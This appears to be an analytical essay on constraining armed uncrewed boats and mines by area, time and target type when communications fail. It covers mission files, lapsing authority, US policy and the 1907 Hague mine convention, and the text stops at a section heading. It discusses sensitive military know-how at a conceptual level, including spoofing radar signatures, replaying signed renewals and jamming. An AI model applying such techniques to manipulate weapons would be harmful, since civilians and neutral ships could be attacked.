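# Limiting autonomous weapons at sea by area, time and target type

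## Why limits are set before launch at sea

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) shows that the US Defense Department's directive, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the chair of the UN talks in Geneva all use similar definitions. Navies are now arming uncrewed boats and submarines that could operate this way for hours or days, in waters where the people who launched them may be unable to reach them. If those people want to control what the weapon attacks, they need to exercise most of that control before launch, by setting where it may attack, for how long, and what kind of target.

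Suppose the United States and China are at war, and a US commander sends an armed uncrewed boat to patrol part of the Philippine Sea for three days. Its orders permit attacks on Chinese warships. For the first nine hours, an operator ashore watches the boat's radar and cameras over a satellite link, ready to approve or refuse each shot. Then the link drops, while the boat still has fuel, missiles and sixty-three hours of patrol left. Nobody ashore can view its camera feeds, tell it about a ceasefire or cancel a bad order.

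Uncrewed boats have already lost their communications in peacetime. In August 2025 a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, left two dozen US Navy uncrewed boats bobbing off the California coast for almost an hour. The boats were meant for a conflict with China, but no Chinese jamming was involved. In tests that April, Starlink had already struggled to carry the data needed to control several boats and flying drones at once. This account comes from Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters story based partly on internal Navy documents.

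### How a boat loses contact

Communications denial is the loss of usable contact between a weapon and its operators through jamming, distance, submersion or damage. Distance is the first problem for the boat in the Philippine Sea. Ordinary high-bandwidth radio reaches little further than the horizon, or about 29 kilometres when one antenna is 4 metres above the water and the other is 25 metres up a ship's mast. Anything further needs a relay, usually a satellite. BAE Systems' *Nautomate*, a 2026 brochure from the British arms manufacturer, describes a control system that comes with a radio link as standard and offers satellite communication as an option for work beyond line of sight.

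An enemy can attack the link between a remotely piloted vessel and its operators. Martyn (2025), in *Robotic Kraken*, lists jamming and spoofing (sending false signals) among the ways to break it.

Communication is harder under water because seawater absorbs most radio signals within a short distance and the alternatives work only over limited ranges. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, distinguishes between whether communication is possible and whether anyone wants it. A submarine drone that never transmits is harder to find, jam or take over. A navy may therefore cut the link on purpose and make lost contact the drone's normal condition, even though it then can't send new orders and may not know where the drone is or whether it still works.

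### Four things to do when the link fails

The boat's designers and commander decide beforehand whether it will next return, wait, stop attacking, or continue within set limits.

Returning to port when contact is lost is the cautious choice, but it gives the enemy an easy way to clear a patrol area. A jammer that covers the area sends every boat in it back to port without a shot, and a drone may follow the boats to the place where they refuel. Most missiles and torpedoes cannot return, and the nearest equivalent is to self-destruct, which means losing the weapon.

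If the outage is short, as it was off California, it makes sense for the boat to hold its position and wait for orders until the link comes back. But a boat that sits still is easy to find and then sink or steal. In December 2016, as Martyn recounts, a Chinese navy ship seized a US Navy underwater glider northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines while the American survey ship that operated it was close by. China returned the glider five days later. In a war, it would presumably keep a captured armed boat, including its software and missiles.

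A boat that responds to jamming only by locking its weapons continues its patrol. It can still record what passes, and an enemy captain who does not know that its weapons are locked may still steer around it. But the commander can no longer use it to attack, and the enemy can choose when this happens by jamming the boat before sailing past. The recordings are also useless until the boat can send them.

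If a boat continues its mission after losing its link, it remains a threat and the enemy loses most of the benefit of jamming, but nobody can correct a mistake. UNIDIR pointed out that over a long mission political aims can change, or the war can end, while a weapon without a link continues under its old orders. The commander also does not learn what the boat has sunk or how many missiles remain, and has to plan the next operation without that information.

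A designer can combine these responses in sequence. The boat might wait an hour in case the fault is brief, resume its patrol with weapons live until the end of the second day, then lock them and head home. Somebody still has to decide whether the boat may ever fire with nobody watching. The military argument for allowing it is strong, because if the boat disarmed itself whenever it lost contact, an enemy could disarm it by cutting its communications.

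Ukraine has met the same problem on land, on a much smaller scale. In ChinaTalk's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz describes Ukrainian weapons that lose their data link to jamming in the last kilometre and carry on to the target, perhaps checking it against a library of permitted targets. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) treat this as a form of limited autonomy whose problems are mostly ones of reliability, predictability and mistaken targeting. That is reasonable for a drone already heading for a target, which covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. The boat has sixty-three hours, more than six thousand times as long, and may not have found anything to attack when the link failed.

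### The limits themselves

A commander who chooses to let the boat continue issues an authorization before launch that states the area, the period and the types of target for which attack is allowed.

The area limit is the boundary outside which the weapon may not attack. The time limit is the moment after which it may no longer attack, even if it has fuel or battery left. This differs from loiter time, the period for which a weapon can wait or search in an area before attacking or stopping. The weapon's endurance caps its loiter time, but the commander sets the time limit, which can be much shorter. The third limit is the target class, the kind of object the weapon may attack, described by features its sensors can measure. "Chinese warship" has to be translated into such features, for example a certain radar signal coming from a hull of a certain length, and many errors can arise because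 the two descriptions don't match exactly.

Armed forces already combine limits on area and time in the kill box. This is a defined area where, for a stated period, weapons may attack permitted targets without separate approval for each attack.

Two further limits often go with these, one on the number of attacks and one on the situation of use, meaning the surroundings in which the weapon may operate. If the boat carries eight missiles and the target class fits a fishery patrol ship as well as a frigate, a cap of two attacks prevents the boat from repeating the error with the other six. To limit the situation of use, a commander might permit attacks only where civilian ships are absent, or only inside a zone that civilian traffic has been told to leave. Such conditions can be hard to meet because, although most of the sea is empty, the parts worth fighting over tend to be crowded. UNIDIR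 was sceptical of describing the open ocean as "uncluttered" for this reason, and its examples of crowded areas included the waters around the disputed islands of the South and East China Seas.

### Three types of control, and the loss of one

In June 2019 the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held a workshop of experts who worked through invented but realistic missions for autonomous weapons, some of them on and under the sea. Out of it came a report a year later. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sort the means of human control into three types:

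- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use: the type of target, the area and duration of operation, the effects of the weapon (including the number of munitions), and fail-safes that make it stop, self-destruct or return.
- Controls on the environment: using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out, at sea for instance by declaring and enforcing an exclusion zone.
- Controls through human–machine interaction: a person supervises the weapon and can step in to veto an attack or shut the weapon down.

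The area limit, the time limit, the target class and the cap on attacks all belong to the first type of control. The situation of use belongs mainly to the second. The operator who watched the boat for nine hours was an example of the third. Communications denial removes that operator altogether, so control has to come from the first two types. Boulanin and colleagues wrote that planners must expect an adversary to jam the link, and that this possibility increases the need for other controls, such as limits on targets and fail-safes.

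In practice, when the link to an autonomous boat is lost, control depends more on the limits set on the weapon before launch than on control of the environment, because losing the link weakens control of the environment too. A commander can warn ships to leave a zone, but enforcing the zone requires someone on the spot, and knowing whether the ships have left requires up-to-date observation. If the boat was the commander's best sensor in that part of the sea, the commander can no longer see the zone well. Satellites and patrol aircraft may still show that a ferry has strayed in, but the commander cannot send that information to the boat.

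Boulanin and colleagues allow that weapons aimed at objects rather than people might not need supervision in some circumstances, if the other two types of control give the user enough certainty that protected people and objects are not at risk. Warships at sea are about as good a candidate for that exception as any. But they also conclude that most foreseeable circumstances call for all three types, and that the longer a weapon runs on its own, the tighter its remaining limits must be, which would mean tight limits for a patrol as long as three days.

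Boulanin and colleagues add that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use, which is awkward for anyone who relies on orders given in advance. An engineer who programmed a list of ship types years earlier does not control today's attack. A commander who signs the authorization an hour before launch, with the specific patrol and area of sea in mind, is much closer to the point of use. But the phase they call "use" runs from activation until the attack is over, which may be fifty hours for the boat. The hardest question to settle about weapons of this kind is whether a judgement made at the start of that period still counts at the end.

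### What navies do now

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes autonomous weapons that armed forces now use to attack missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often under human supervision. It also warns that the constraints on where armed forces may use these weapons, and against which targets, are loosening.

In a 2026 trial, BAE Systems kept to the older pattern of having a human approve the target before the weapon fires. *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (Bahtic, 19 November 2026) reports that the company fitted its Nautomate control system to a 14-metre fast boat that was not designed for autonomous operation. In one scenario, the boat patrolled an area, identified a simulated threat vessel and chased it without human help. In the other, it fired live ammunition from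 a remote weapon station, but only after a human operator had identified the target as a threat and authorized the attack. The weapon station could then fire only at that target. According to BAE, the system scored direct hits from about one kilometre, while a former Royal Marine working the gun by hand had to close to about 500 metres for similar results.

The software steered and fired, and a person chose the targets. That requires a working communications link when the choice is made. BAE is clearly considering missions without one. Its brochure lists a lost-communication protocol among the safety features, along with geofencing, which keeps a vessel inside set operating areas and out of prohibited ones. BAE also recommends the system's two highest levels of autonomy for missions on which communications may be compromised, and at the highest level the vessel needs no human oversight. A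 geofence restricts where a vessel may sail rather than where it may attack, but the technology for an area limit is already on sale.

Other trials in 2026 moved weapons toward places where the communications link is weakest. Off California in early October, small underwater vehicles launched from an uncrewed boat made simulated attacks on surface targets over the horizon, according to Marine Link's *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise* (2026). The same month, Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* reported that the Royal Navy had fired a heavyweight torpedo from an uncrewed submarine, the 12-metre XV Excalibur, for the first time. These tests show that the hardware for unsupervised attacks is becoming available, but not that any navy intends to allow them.

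### A chosen target, or a search for one

The limits matter less when someone has chosen the target before launch. For example, a commander may send a missile at a particular ship that staff have identified. Sari argues that the operator in this case can and must check that the target is lawful before launching. The limits then serve mostly as a safeguard in case the missile misses that ship and homes in on another.

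The patrol boat's commander, by contrast, has approved a category of target, and the boat searches for members of it. No one can check the actual target before launch because no one yet knows which ship it will be, so Sari argues that the legal duty to verify a target cannot be fully met when the weapon is switched on. The Israeli Harpy, a flying munition that homes in on radar transmitters, is an established weapon of this type. CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* explains that the Harpy can search for up to nine hours but attacks only within an area and a band of radio frequencies that a human selected beforehand. CEPA therefore considers its behaviour predictable, while granting that it could still cause collateral damage. Predictable here means that people know in advance what type of target the Harpy will hit, but not which radar it will be or who will be near it.

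In practice, the two kinds of weapon can be hard to tell apart. The Pentagon's category for weapons sent at chosen targets also includes "specific target groups", and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that it is unclear how much the phrase covers. A formation of enemy warships might qualify. Ships also move, so a weapon sent at a destroyer that a satellite photographed some hours ago has to look for it among whatever else is there. The older the photograph, the more the attack resembles a search. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, treats autonomy as a matter of degree, based on how much discretion the weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, given both its technology and people's choices about its use.

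The authorization can be seen as one of the places where people decide how much discretion to give an autonomous boat. A small area, a short period and a narrow target class leave the boat few choices, even if it loses its communications link. Boulanin and colleagues say that whoever uses such a weapon must be reasonably certain of its effects where it will operate and exercise real judgement over the specific attack. Those willing to send the boat despite the risk of losing the link argue that a well-drawn authorization can meet both requirements, so a person who sets good limits in advance still controls the attack.

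## How an authorization is written, checked on board and ended

### From an order to a mission file

The commander of the patrol boat in the Philippine Sea gives an order in ordinary language: attack Chinese warships in the patrol area until noon on the third day, and make no more than two attacks. The boat's software can't use that sentence, so staff have to turn it into a mission file, a set of numbers and conditions that the software can compare with sensor readings. The area becomes a list of coordinates, and noon becomes a time in UTC. "Chinese warships" becomes a range of hull lengths and a set of radar signals.

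The commander then approves the file with a digital signature, a code computed from the file's contents and a secret key. The boat's software checks the signature when it loads the file. If anyone has altered even one coordinate since the commander signed, the check fails and the weapons stay locked. The signature does not catch mistakes made before signing. If someone types a corner of the area as 132 degrees east instead of 123, the signature is still valid, although at 20 degrees north the corner is about 940 kilometres from where it should be.

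The commander needs to see how the boat will behave under the file. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests rehearsing slow missions in a simulation that runs faster than real time, so that a person can follow them without losing attention. At a hundred times normal speed, the three-day patrol takes 43 minutes. The commander could watch the simulated boat meet a ferry, a coastguard cutter and a destroyer with its radar off, and correct the file before signing it.

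Devitt's rehearsal is part of a larger proposal, the advance control directive, a document that governs an autonomous system during a stated period when people cannot reach it. Devitt takes the idea from medicine, where patients write advance care directives about the treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. The suggested contents include the types of mission the commander authorizes, the commander's goals and appetite for risk, who is responsible for what, and the records the machine must keep for a later review. There is no separate entry for an expiry time, though the definition assumes a fixed period. Devitt counts smart torpedoes sent to disable a ship among the less controversial uses. Devitt does not endorse weapons that select their own targets, but argues that anyone who thinks one is justified should have to write such a directive for it.

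Devitt admits that the medical comparison also gives reason for caution. Researchers have often failed to find that advance care directives improve the outcomes that matter, because illness takes turns that nobody planned for. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions and plan for those. This is a fair answer for a boat with one job in open water, but a weaker one once an enemy has studied how such boats behave and creates situations that the planners did not prepare for.

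Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, start instead from the way officers command people. They object to "meaningful human control", a popular phrase in debates about these weapons, because they think it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They prefer to build on mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates work out how to get there. But the boat has only the conditions in its file and can't recognize, as a lieutenant can, that an order no longer makes sense. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" on whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. Devitt expects orders for machines to spell out far more options and conditions than a human subordinate would need. Devitt's approach seems safer for a boat that may fire with nobody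 watching.

Both are still proposals. Devitt offers only a method for developing such directives, and Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their concept with an invented mission.

### The check before an attack

When the boat's sensors pick up a possible target, the software runs four tests, and it may fire only if the target passes all of them:

*Attack allowed = inside the area AND before expiry AND in the target class AND attacks remaining*

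Failing any one test stops the attack, however strong the results on the others. If the software instead added the results into a single score, the boat might fire on a ship that is almost certainly a destroyer but lies two kilometres outside the boundary.

| Commander's order | Entry in the mission file | Test on board | When the result is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the patrol area | Coordinates of the boundary | The target is inside, with a margin for navigation error | The boat has no reliable position |
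| Until noon on day three | Expiry time in UTC | The missile would arrive before expiry | The clock has reset, or two clocks disagree |
| Chinese warships | Hull lengths and radar signals | The sensors measure a match on both | The ship's radar is off |
| No more than two attacks | The number 2 | The counter is above zero | A fault has damaged the counter's memory |

The time test has to use the moment of impact, because a missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes two minutes to cover 30 kilometres. If a boat fired from that distance one minute before its authorization expired, the missile would hit one minute after. The boat should lower its count of remaining attacks by one before the missile leaves, and store the new number in memory that survives a power cut. Otherwise a software crash at the moment of firing could restore the old number and give the boat an extra attack.

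Of the four tests, only the target-class test can protect a fishing boat in the middle of the patrol area on the second day. The other three correctly come out true, because the fishing boat is inside the area, the authorization has not expired, and the weapon has attacks left. If the target-class test wrongly classifies the fishing boat as a warship, nothing else in the check will prevent the attack.

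### Unknown is different from false

Any of the four tests can come back unknown, as the table shows. An unknown result must never count as a pass, so the boat holds its fire unless all four results are true. What the boat does next should depend on whether a result is false or unknown. If a ship is outside the area, the boat should leave it alone and continue its patrol. If the ship's type is unknown, it makes sense to look again, perhaps by moving to get a better camera view or waiting for the ship to switch on its radar. If another test is already false, there is no point in looking again, because the attack would be prohibited whatever the ship's type.

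A programmer can accidentally write an area limit that allows an attack when the boat has lost its position. Many programming languages represent a missing number with a special value called NaN, for "not a number", and any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. Suppose the programmer writes the limit as "do not fire if the target is outside the boundary". If jamming has removed the boat's position, the test for "outside" is false, so the software allows the attack. A commander would think "fire only if the target is inside the boundary" meant the same thing, but under that rule the false comparison would make the boat hold its fire.

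A reading can also be too old to use. The software will compare a two-hour-old position with the boundary unless the engineers have set a maximum age for readings. Once a reading passes that age, the software should treat it as unknown.

A boat that holds fire whenever a test gives no usable answer will miss some legitimate targets. If each of the four tests gives a usable answer 90% of the time, and the gaps are independent, all four do so only about 66% of the time. The enemy can lower this figure further by jamming satellite navigation and sailing with radars off. Navies will therefore be tempted to let the software replace an unknown value with its best guess. The commander should at least decide before launch whether to allow this for each test, because guessing a ship's identity puts different people at risk than guessing the time does.

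### The Golden Horde test

In December 2020 the US Air Force Research Laboratory tested preloaded rules on real weapons in the Golden Horde programme. An F-16 fighter dropped two Small Diameter Bombs, which are glide bombs, modified to exchange data by radio. The laboratory reported that the bombs established a link with each other and that their seekers detected a GPS jammer. Their software checked the jammer against rules that mission planners had approved beforehand and rejected it because it was not the highest-priority target. The bombs then jointly identified the two highest-priority targets.

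An improper software load then prevented the test's new guidance commands from reaching the bombs' navigation systems. Without updated target locations, both bombs flew to a fail-safe location that planners had chosen in advance.

The preloaded rules worked, but the connection between the decision and the steering did not. Testers could not have found this fault by checking the rules alone. Planners must also choose a default place for a falling bomb to go, because it has to land somewhere. A patrol boat has a better default, which is not to fire, but once it has launched a missile, that missile also has to come down somewhere. Staff can keep people away from the fail-safe point on a test range, but at sea, a point that was empty when the commander signed the file may have a ferry on it two days later.

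### Authority that lapses

The four tests don't show whether the commander still wants the attack. Designers can account for this in two ways. With revocable authority, the boat may attack until it receives a cancellation. With lapsing authority, its permission expires at a set time unless it receives a renewal first. Lapsing authority resembles a device on some trains that applies the brakes if the driver lets go of a handle.

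While the link works, the commander can end either kind of authority quickly. If the link fails, the commander can no longer reach the boat to cancel or confirm the mission. A boat with revocable authority then stays armed even if the commander wants to cancel, while one with lapsing authority disarms even if the commander still approves of the mission. Lapsing authority is therefore the only safe choice for a boat that may lose contact.

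Suppose the boat gets its last renewal at hour nine, just before the link drops, and each renewal lasts six hours. At hour ten the commander learns that the order was a mistake and cancels it, but the cancellation never reaches the boat. With revocable authority, the boat stays armed for the remaining sixty-two hours of the patrol, whereas with lapsing authority it locks its weapons at hour fifteen, five hours after the cancellation. Lapsing authority limits how long a withdrawn order can stay in effect to one renewal period, plus any error in the boat's clock. With revocable authority, the order can stay in effect until the fuel or the missiles run out, which is also why a recall after a ceasefire is so hard to guarantee.

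The drawback is that an enemy can disarm the boat by jamming its communications. If each renewal lasts six hours and the commander sends one every hour, the last one to get through will be up to an hour old when the jamming begins, so the enemy has to jam for between five and six hours. In the example, if the jamming then continues to the end of the patrol, the boat spends fifty-seven of its seventy-two hours unable to attack. By choosing how long a renewal lasts, the commander sets both how long the enemy must jam and how long a mistaken order can last. With renewals that last a full day, the enemy has to jam for about four times as long, but a mistaken order can also last for up to a day. If one renewal period covers the whole patrol, jamming can't disarm the boat, and only the ordinary time limit in its authorization applies.

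Engineers can make jamming harder without changing that number. A signed renewal needs only about a hundred bytes, far less than live video, so the commander can send it slowly and repeatedly on several frequencies. The boat only has to receive the signal, so it does not reveal its position by transmitting. Each renewal also needs its own serial number and expiry time. Without them, an enemy could record an old renewal and rebroadcast it to keep the boat armed, perhaps hoping it would sink a neutral vessel and embarrass the United States.

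*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal framework for AI systems, which could include rules of this kind. Its definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons. An independent registry would tie each system to a legally responsible person. A "smart legal instrument", a set of legal terms that software can evaluate, would apply every time the system acted. The paper treats a military mission plan as one such instrument and also provides for a "legal kill switch" that ends a system's authority.

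For a boat out of contact, the mission plan would be far more useful than the kill switch. If the plan contained the boundary and the expiry time, the onboard software could end the boat's authority at those limits without receiving a message. A kill switch that depends on a message would, like revocable authority, require contact. Blycha and colleagues also want each instrument to apply the law in force at the time of the act, but an isolated boat would have only the law as of its last update. They have published open-source protocols for the architecture, but still list a formal threat model and empirical validation among the open questions. The controls that navies can buy or have seen in flight are simpler: the geofence and lost-communication protocol in BAE's control system, and the preloaded rules in the Golden Horde bombs.

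### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required a weapon to complete its engagements within the timeframe its commander and operator intended, or else stop or seek more input from an operator. The version that replaced it, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), added a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". It kept the requirement to stop or seek input, so a boat that cannot meet these limits has to stop if it has no link to an operator.

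Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, takes the new wording to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, so this reading deserves some weight. But the directive sets no maximum area or duration. A commander who intended a boat to hunt across the entire Philippine Sea for a month could argue that the mission complied. The wording also applies to engagements, and an engagement may last a few minutes after a search lasting days. Scharre's reading therefore holds only if the limits cover the search too. Scharre also points out that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons met these requirements, and now has to provide only "sufficient confidence", which is a weaker standard of proof.

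Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. The 2012 text barred such weapons on uncrewed platforms from starting to select their own targets if they lost communications. The 2023 text omits this rule. The omission probably changed little, because the 2023 text exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no autonomous mode.

The patrol boat would need that review anyway. Under the 2023 definitions, an operator can select a particular flotilla of enemy vessels as a target, but not a general class such as Chinese warships. Three senior officials would have to approve the boat before formal development, and three before the Navy fielded it. Before development, they must verify that its design keeps engagements within the intended time and area. A substantial change to its intended targets or surroundings would require a fresh approval, which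 limits what a commander can put in a mission file. In an urgent case the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review, but not the general policy that engagements must stay within limits of time and area.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly the Pentagon applies all this. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process.

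### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year after that. As of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

The memorandum gives reasons both for and against letting a boat's authority lapse. It calls for military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a boat that has lost its link, which is an argument for short renewal periods. But the memorandum also tells agencies to make sure that no adversary can disable an AI system that US forces depend on. A boat that disarms after six hours of jamming gives an adversary that ability.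 Whoever writes the new directive will have to decide how much of one aim to give up for the other.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the speed of the revision a week after Trump signed the memorandum. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. After such an incident, allies might withdraw US access to bases or airspace, which would give adversaries a reason to cause one by manipulating weapons the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June to six questions, including how the department would guard against this manipulation and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory.

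The worry about manipulation applies to mission files. If China learned which radar signals were on the boat's target list, it could transmit one of them from a drone beside a Philippine or Japanese ship of about the right length. All four tests might then come out true. A rushed revision could leave testers less time to find this weakness, though it would not be the cause.

### When the controlling ship is lost

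Suppose a US frigate controls six of these boats, and a missile sinks the frigate. The boats stop receiving messages, as they would if the enemy were jamming the frigate. If their authority lasts until someone revokes it, all six stay armed under the orders of a commander who may be dead. If it lapses without renewal, they lock their weapons within one renewal period unless somebody else takes over.

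Navies have long had rules for who takes over command, and the White House memorandum describes the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". To take over an uncrewed boat, a successor needs more than the right rank. They need the secret key to sign a renewal that the boat will accept, and copies of the mission files to know what the renewal permits. Knowing roughly where the boats are and how many attacks they have left would also help.

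Devitt suggests that a higher commander should understand the directive for every autonomous system in the force and take ultimate responsibility for its use. In practice, the frigate would have to send its mission files to a headquarters or another ship before launching the boats, because it may not be able to afterwards. Each file could then name the people who may renew it, in order of succession. However, each additional ship that holds a key gives the enemy another chance to capture one.

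The frigate may also still be afloat, with only its radios jammed. Two commanders might then send the same boat conflicting messages, each believing they are in charge. The cautious rule is to let a cancellation from anyone on the list override a renewal from anyone else. This would let an enemy with a stolen key easily disarm the boats, but the alternative would let the same enemy keep them armed after the boats' own navy had tried to stop them.

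If a computer on another ship sent the renewals automatically to avoid the succession problem, a renewal would prove only that the transmitter had power. The computer could keep the boats armed long after everyone who had approved the patrol was dead, so the boats would in effect be back to revocable authority. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should extend its definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that selects targets and directs weapons. Software that prolonged a boat's permission to attack would not quite fit that description, but it would have much the same effect on who gets attacked.

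A person should therefore have to approve each renewal, preferably after reading the latest reports from the area. This may achieve little if renewals are too frequent. An officer who renewed the authorizations of six boats separately every hour would make more than four hundred approvals in three days, and would probably stop reading the reports well before the end.

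## Naval mines as an early case of fixed limits

A naval mine is an explosive charge that a navy leaves in the water to go off when a ship comes close. It is the oldest sea weapon still in use that attacks without any contact with the people who launched it. The crew that laid a mine may be in another ocean when it explodes, and they have no link to it that an enemy could jam. Mines fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon almost word for word, although the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons exempts them. For more than a century, navies have limited where mines lie, when they are live and what sets them off, much as a commander would limit the patrol boat in the Philippine Sea. Mines therefore offer a long record of what happens to such limits after the people who set them have left.

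### How the limits are built in

A moored mine floats below the surface on a cable attached to an anchor, while a bottom mine lies on the seabed under its own weight. In both cases the area limit is physical, so the mine needs no satellite navigation to stay in place, though its position is not exact. If a current tilts a moored mine's 100-metre cable by 20 degrees, the mine moves 34 metres sideways and 6 metres down. Minelayers chart the positions because their own ships have to avoid the field and somebody may have to clear it later.

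Designers limit when a mine is active by building in a delay before it arms, which protects the crew laying it and can also give other ships time to leave. Later, a timer can deactivate the mine, or its battery can run flat. Many older contact mines don't depend on a battery that runs down. A ship that breaks one of their horns sets off a chemical reaction that produces the current that detonates the mine, so these mines can stay dangerous for decades.

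A mine's trigger determines what types of ship can set it off. A contact mine explodes when any hull strikes it, whether the ship is a destroyer or a fishing boat. Influence mines respond to a ship's magnetic field, its noise or the change in water pressure as it passes, and designers can exclude some ships by requiring a combination of these signals. None of these signals shows a ship's nationality, and a tanker may produce much the same readings as a naval supply ship. Each mine is also limited to one attack.

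The US mining of Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, shows that a time limit can work well but still needs checking. On 9 May 1972, US aircraft dropped 36 mines in the approaches, with a 72-hour arming delay so that foreign ships could leave. Over the following months they dropped thousands more along the coast and in rivers. The Navy had set the mines to deactivate themselves, and when it swept the waters in 1973, it set off only one. The sweep still took about six months. The Navy also sailed an old landing ship packed with foam through the Haiphong channel several times to prove that it was safe.

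### The one-hour rule

Russia and Japan used contact mines so freely in their 1904–05 war that other governments sought rules to protect merchant shipping. The delegate from China, which had been neutral, told the 1907 Hague peace conference that mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese fishermen and coastal sailors. The conference produced *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), which is still the main treaty on the subject.

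Article 1 of the 1907 Hague Convention VIII forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. It also forbids laying anchored contact mines that stay live after breaking loose from their moorings, and using torpedoes that stay live after missing their target.

The one-hour limit was a compromise. Britain wanted to ban unanchored contact mines, but other navies wanted to be able to drop them in the path of a pursuing fleet, and an hour is long enough for that. The limit also restricts where a mine can do harm, since a two-knot current carries a floating mine only 3.7 kilometres in an hour.

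The time limit runs from the moment control ends, however long after launch that is. A similar rule would lock the patrol boat's weapons within an hour of losing its link, compared with up to six hours under the renewals described earlier. The convention does not cover boats that fire missiles, and a boat that can still check its own position is more predictable than a drifting mine. But the delegates of 1907 faced the same problem, a live weapon that nobody can still direct, and they set a much shorter limit than planners of a three-day patrol would want.

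An anchored mine has no such deadline. It may stay live and unwatched for as long as its mooring holds, and the state that laid it promises only to do its utmost to make it harmless "within a limited time". If the cable breaks, the mine must become harmless immediately. The convention therefore accepts a weak time limit only while the mooring keeps the mine within a fixed area. Designers can comply by fitting a switch that stays in the live position only while the cable pulls on it. If rust or marine growth jams the switch, the mine can remain live after it breaks loose.

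### Warnings, and the exception for military need

A state at war that stops watching its anchored mines must notify shipowners and other governments of the danger zones, but only "as soon as military exigencies permit". The state judges for itself when that is, and the convention sets no latest date. Ships avoid a minefield they know about, so a secret one sinks more of them. A navy hoping to ambush a fleet would therefore keep quiet for as long as it could, whereas the United States announced the mining of Haiphong at once because it wanted to close the port. Neutral states that mine their own coasts must give notice in advance.

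The convention has other gaps. It forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so a navy can avoid the ban by claiming a second purpose. It also applies only if every state in the war has joined. The United States ratified it in 1909, according to the National Security Archive's copy of the treaty, and China acceded in 1917, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. It would therefore bind both in a war between them, but would formally cease to bind either if a state outside the convention joined the fighting.

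Haines (2014), in *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 and does not cover modern influence mines, but that it has influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, write that its basic restrictions now apply to all naval mines. The treaty's one-hour limit applies only to unanchored contact mines, but the underlying duty to keep control of a mine or make it harmless applies more widely.

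### CAPTOR, a mine that fired a torpedo

The US Navy's Mark 60 CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was in service from about 1979 until the early 2000s. It was a capsule moored in deep water with a homing torpedo inside. When its sensors detected the sound of a submarine, it released the torpedo, which chased the submarine.

CAPTOR was limited by area, time and target type. The mooring fixed the capsule's position, and the torpedo's range limited the chase. The battery ran out after some months. The capsule targeted only submarines and ignored ships on the surface. This protected civilians unusually well because, as Sparrow and Lucas (2016) point out in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, there is virtually no legitimate commercial traffic under water. It protected friendly and neutral submarines less well. The Navy would presumably have laid CAPTOR where it expected only Soviet submarines,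 because the sensors could not distinguish them from others.

CAPTOR's torpedo made the area limit much looser. If an ordinary mine is dangerous within 30 metres and a CAPTOR capsule can attack a submarine within one kilometre, the capsule covers about 1,100 times the area, and its torpedo may follow the target out of that circle. CAPTOR's limits show careful design, but no navy ever used it in a war, so we don't know how well they would have worked.

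Sparrow and Lucas argue that the sensor that finds a ship does not have to be next to the explosive that sinks it. They expect navies to deploy large networks of sensors that pass targets to a few armed uncrewed submarines waiting nearby. They also suggest that an autonomous torpedo is in effect a "'swimming' mine".

### Uncrewed minelayers

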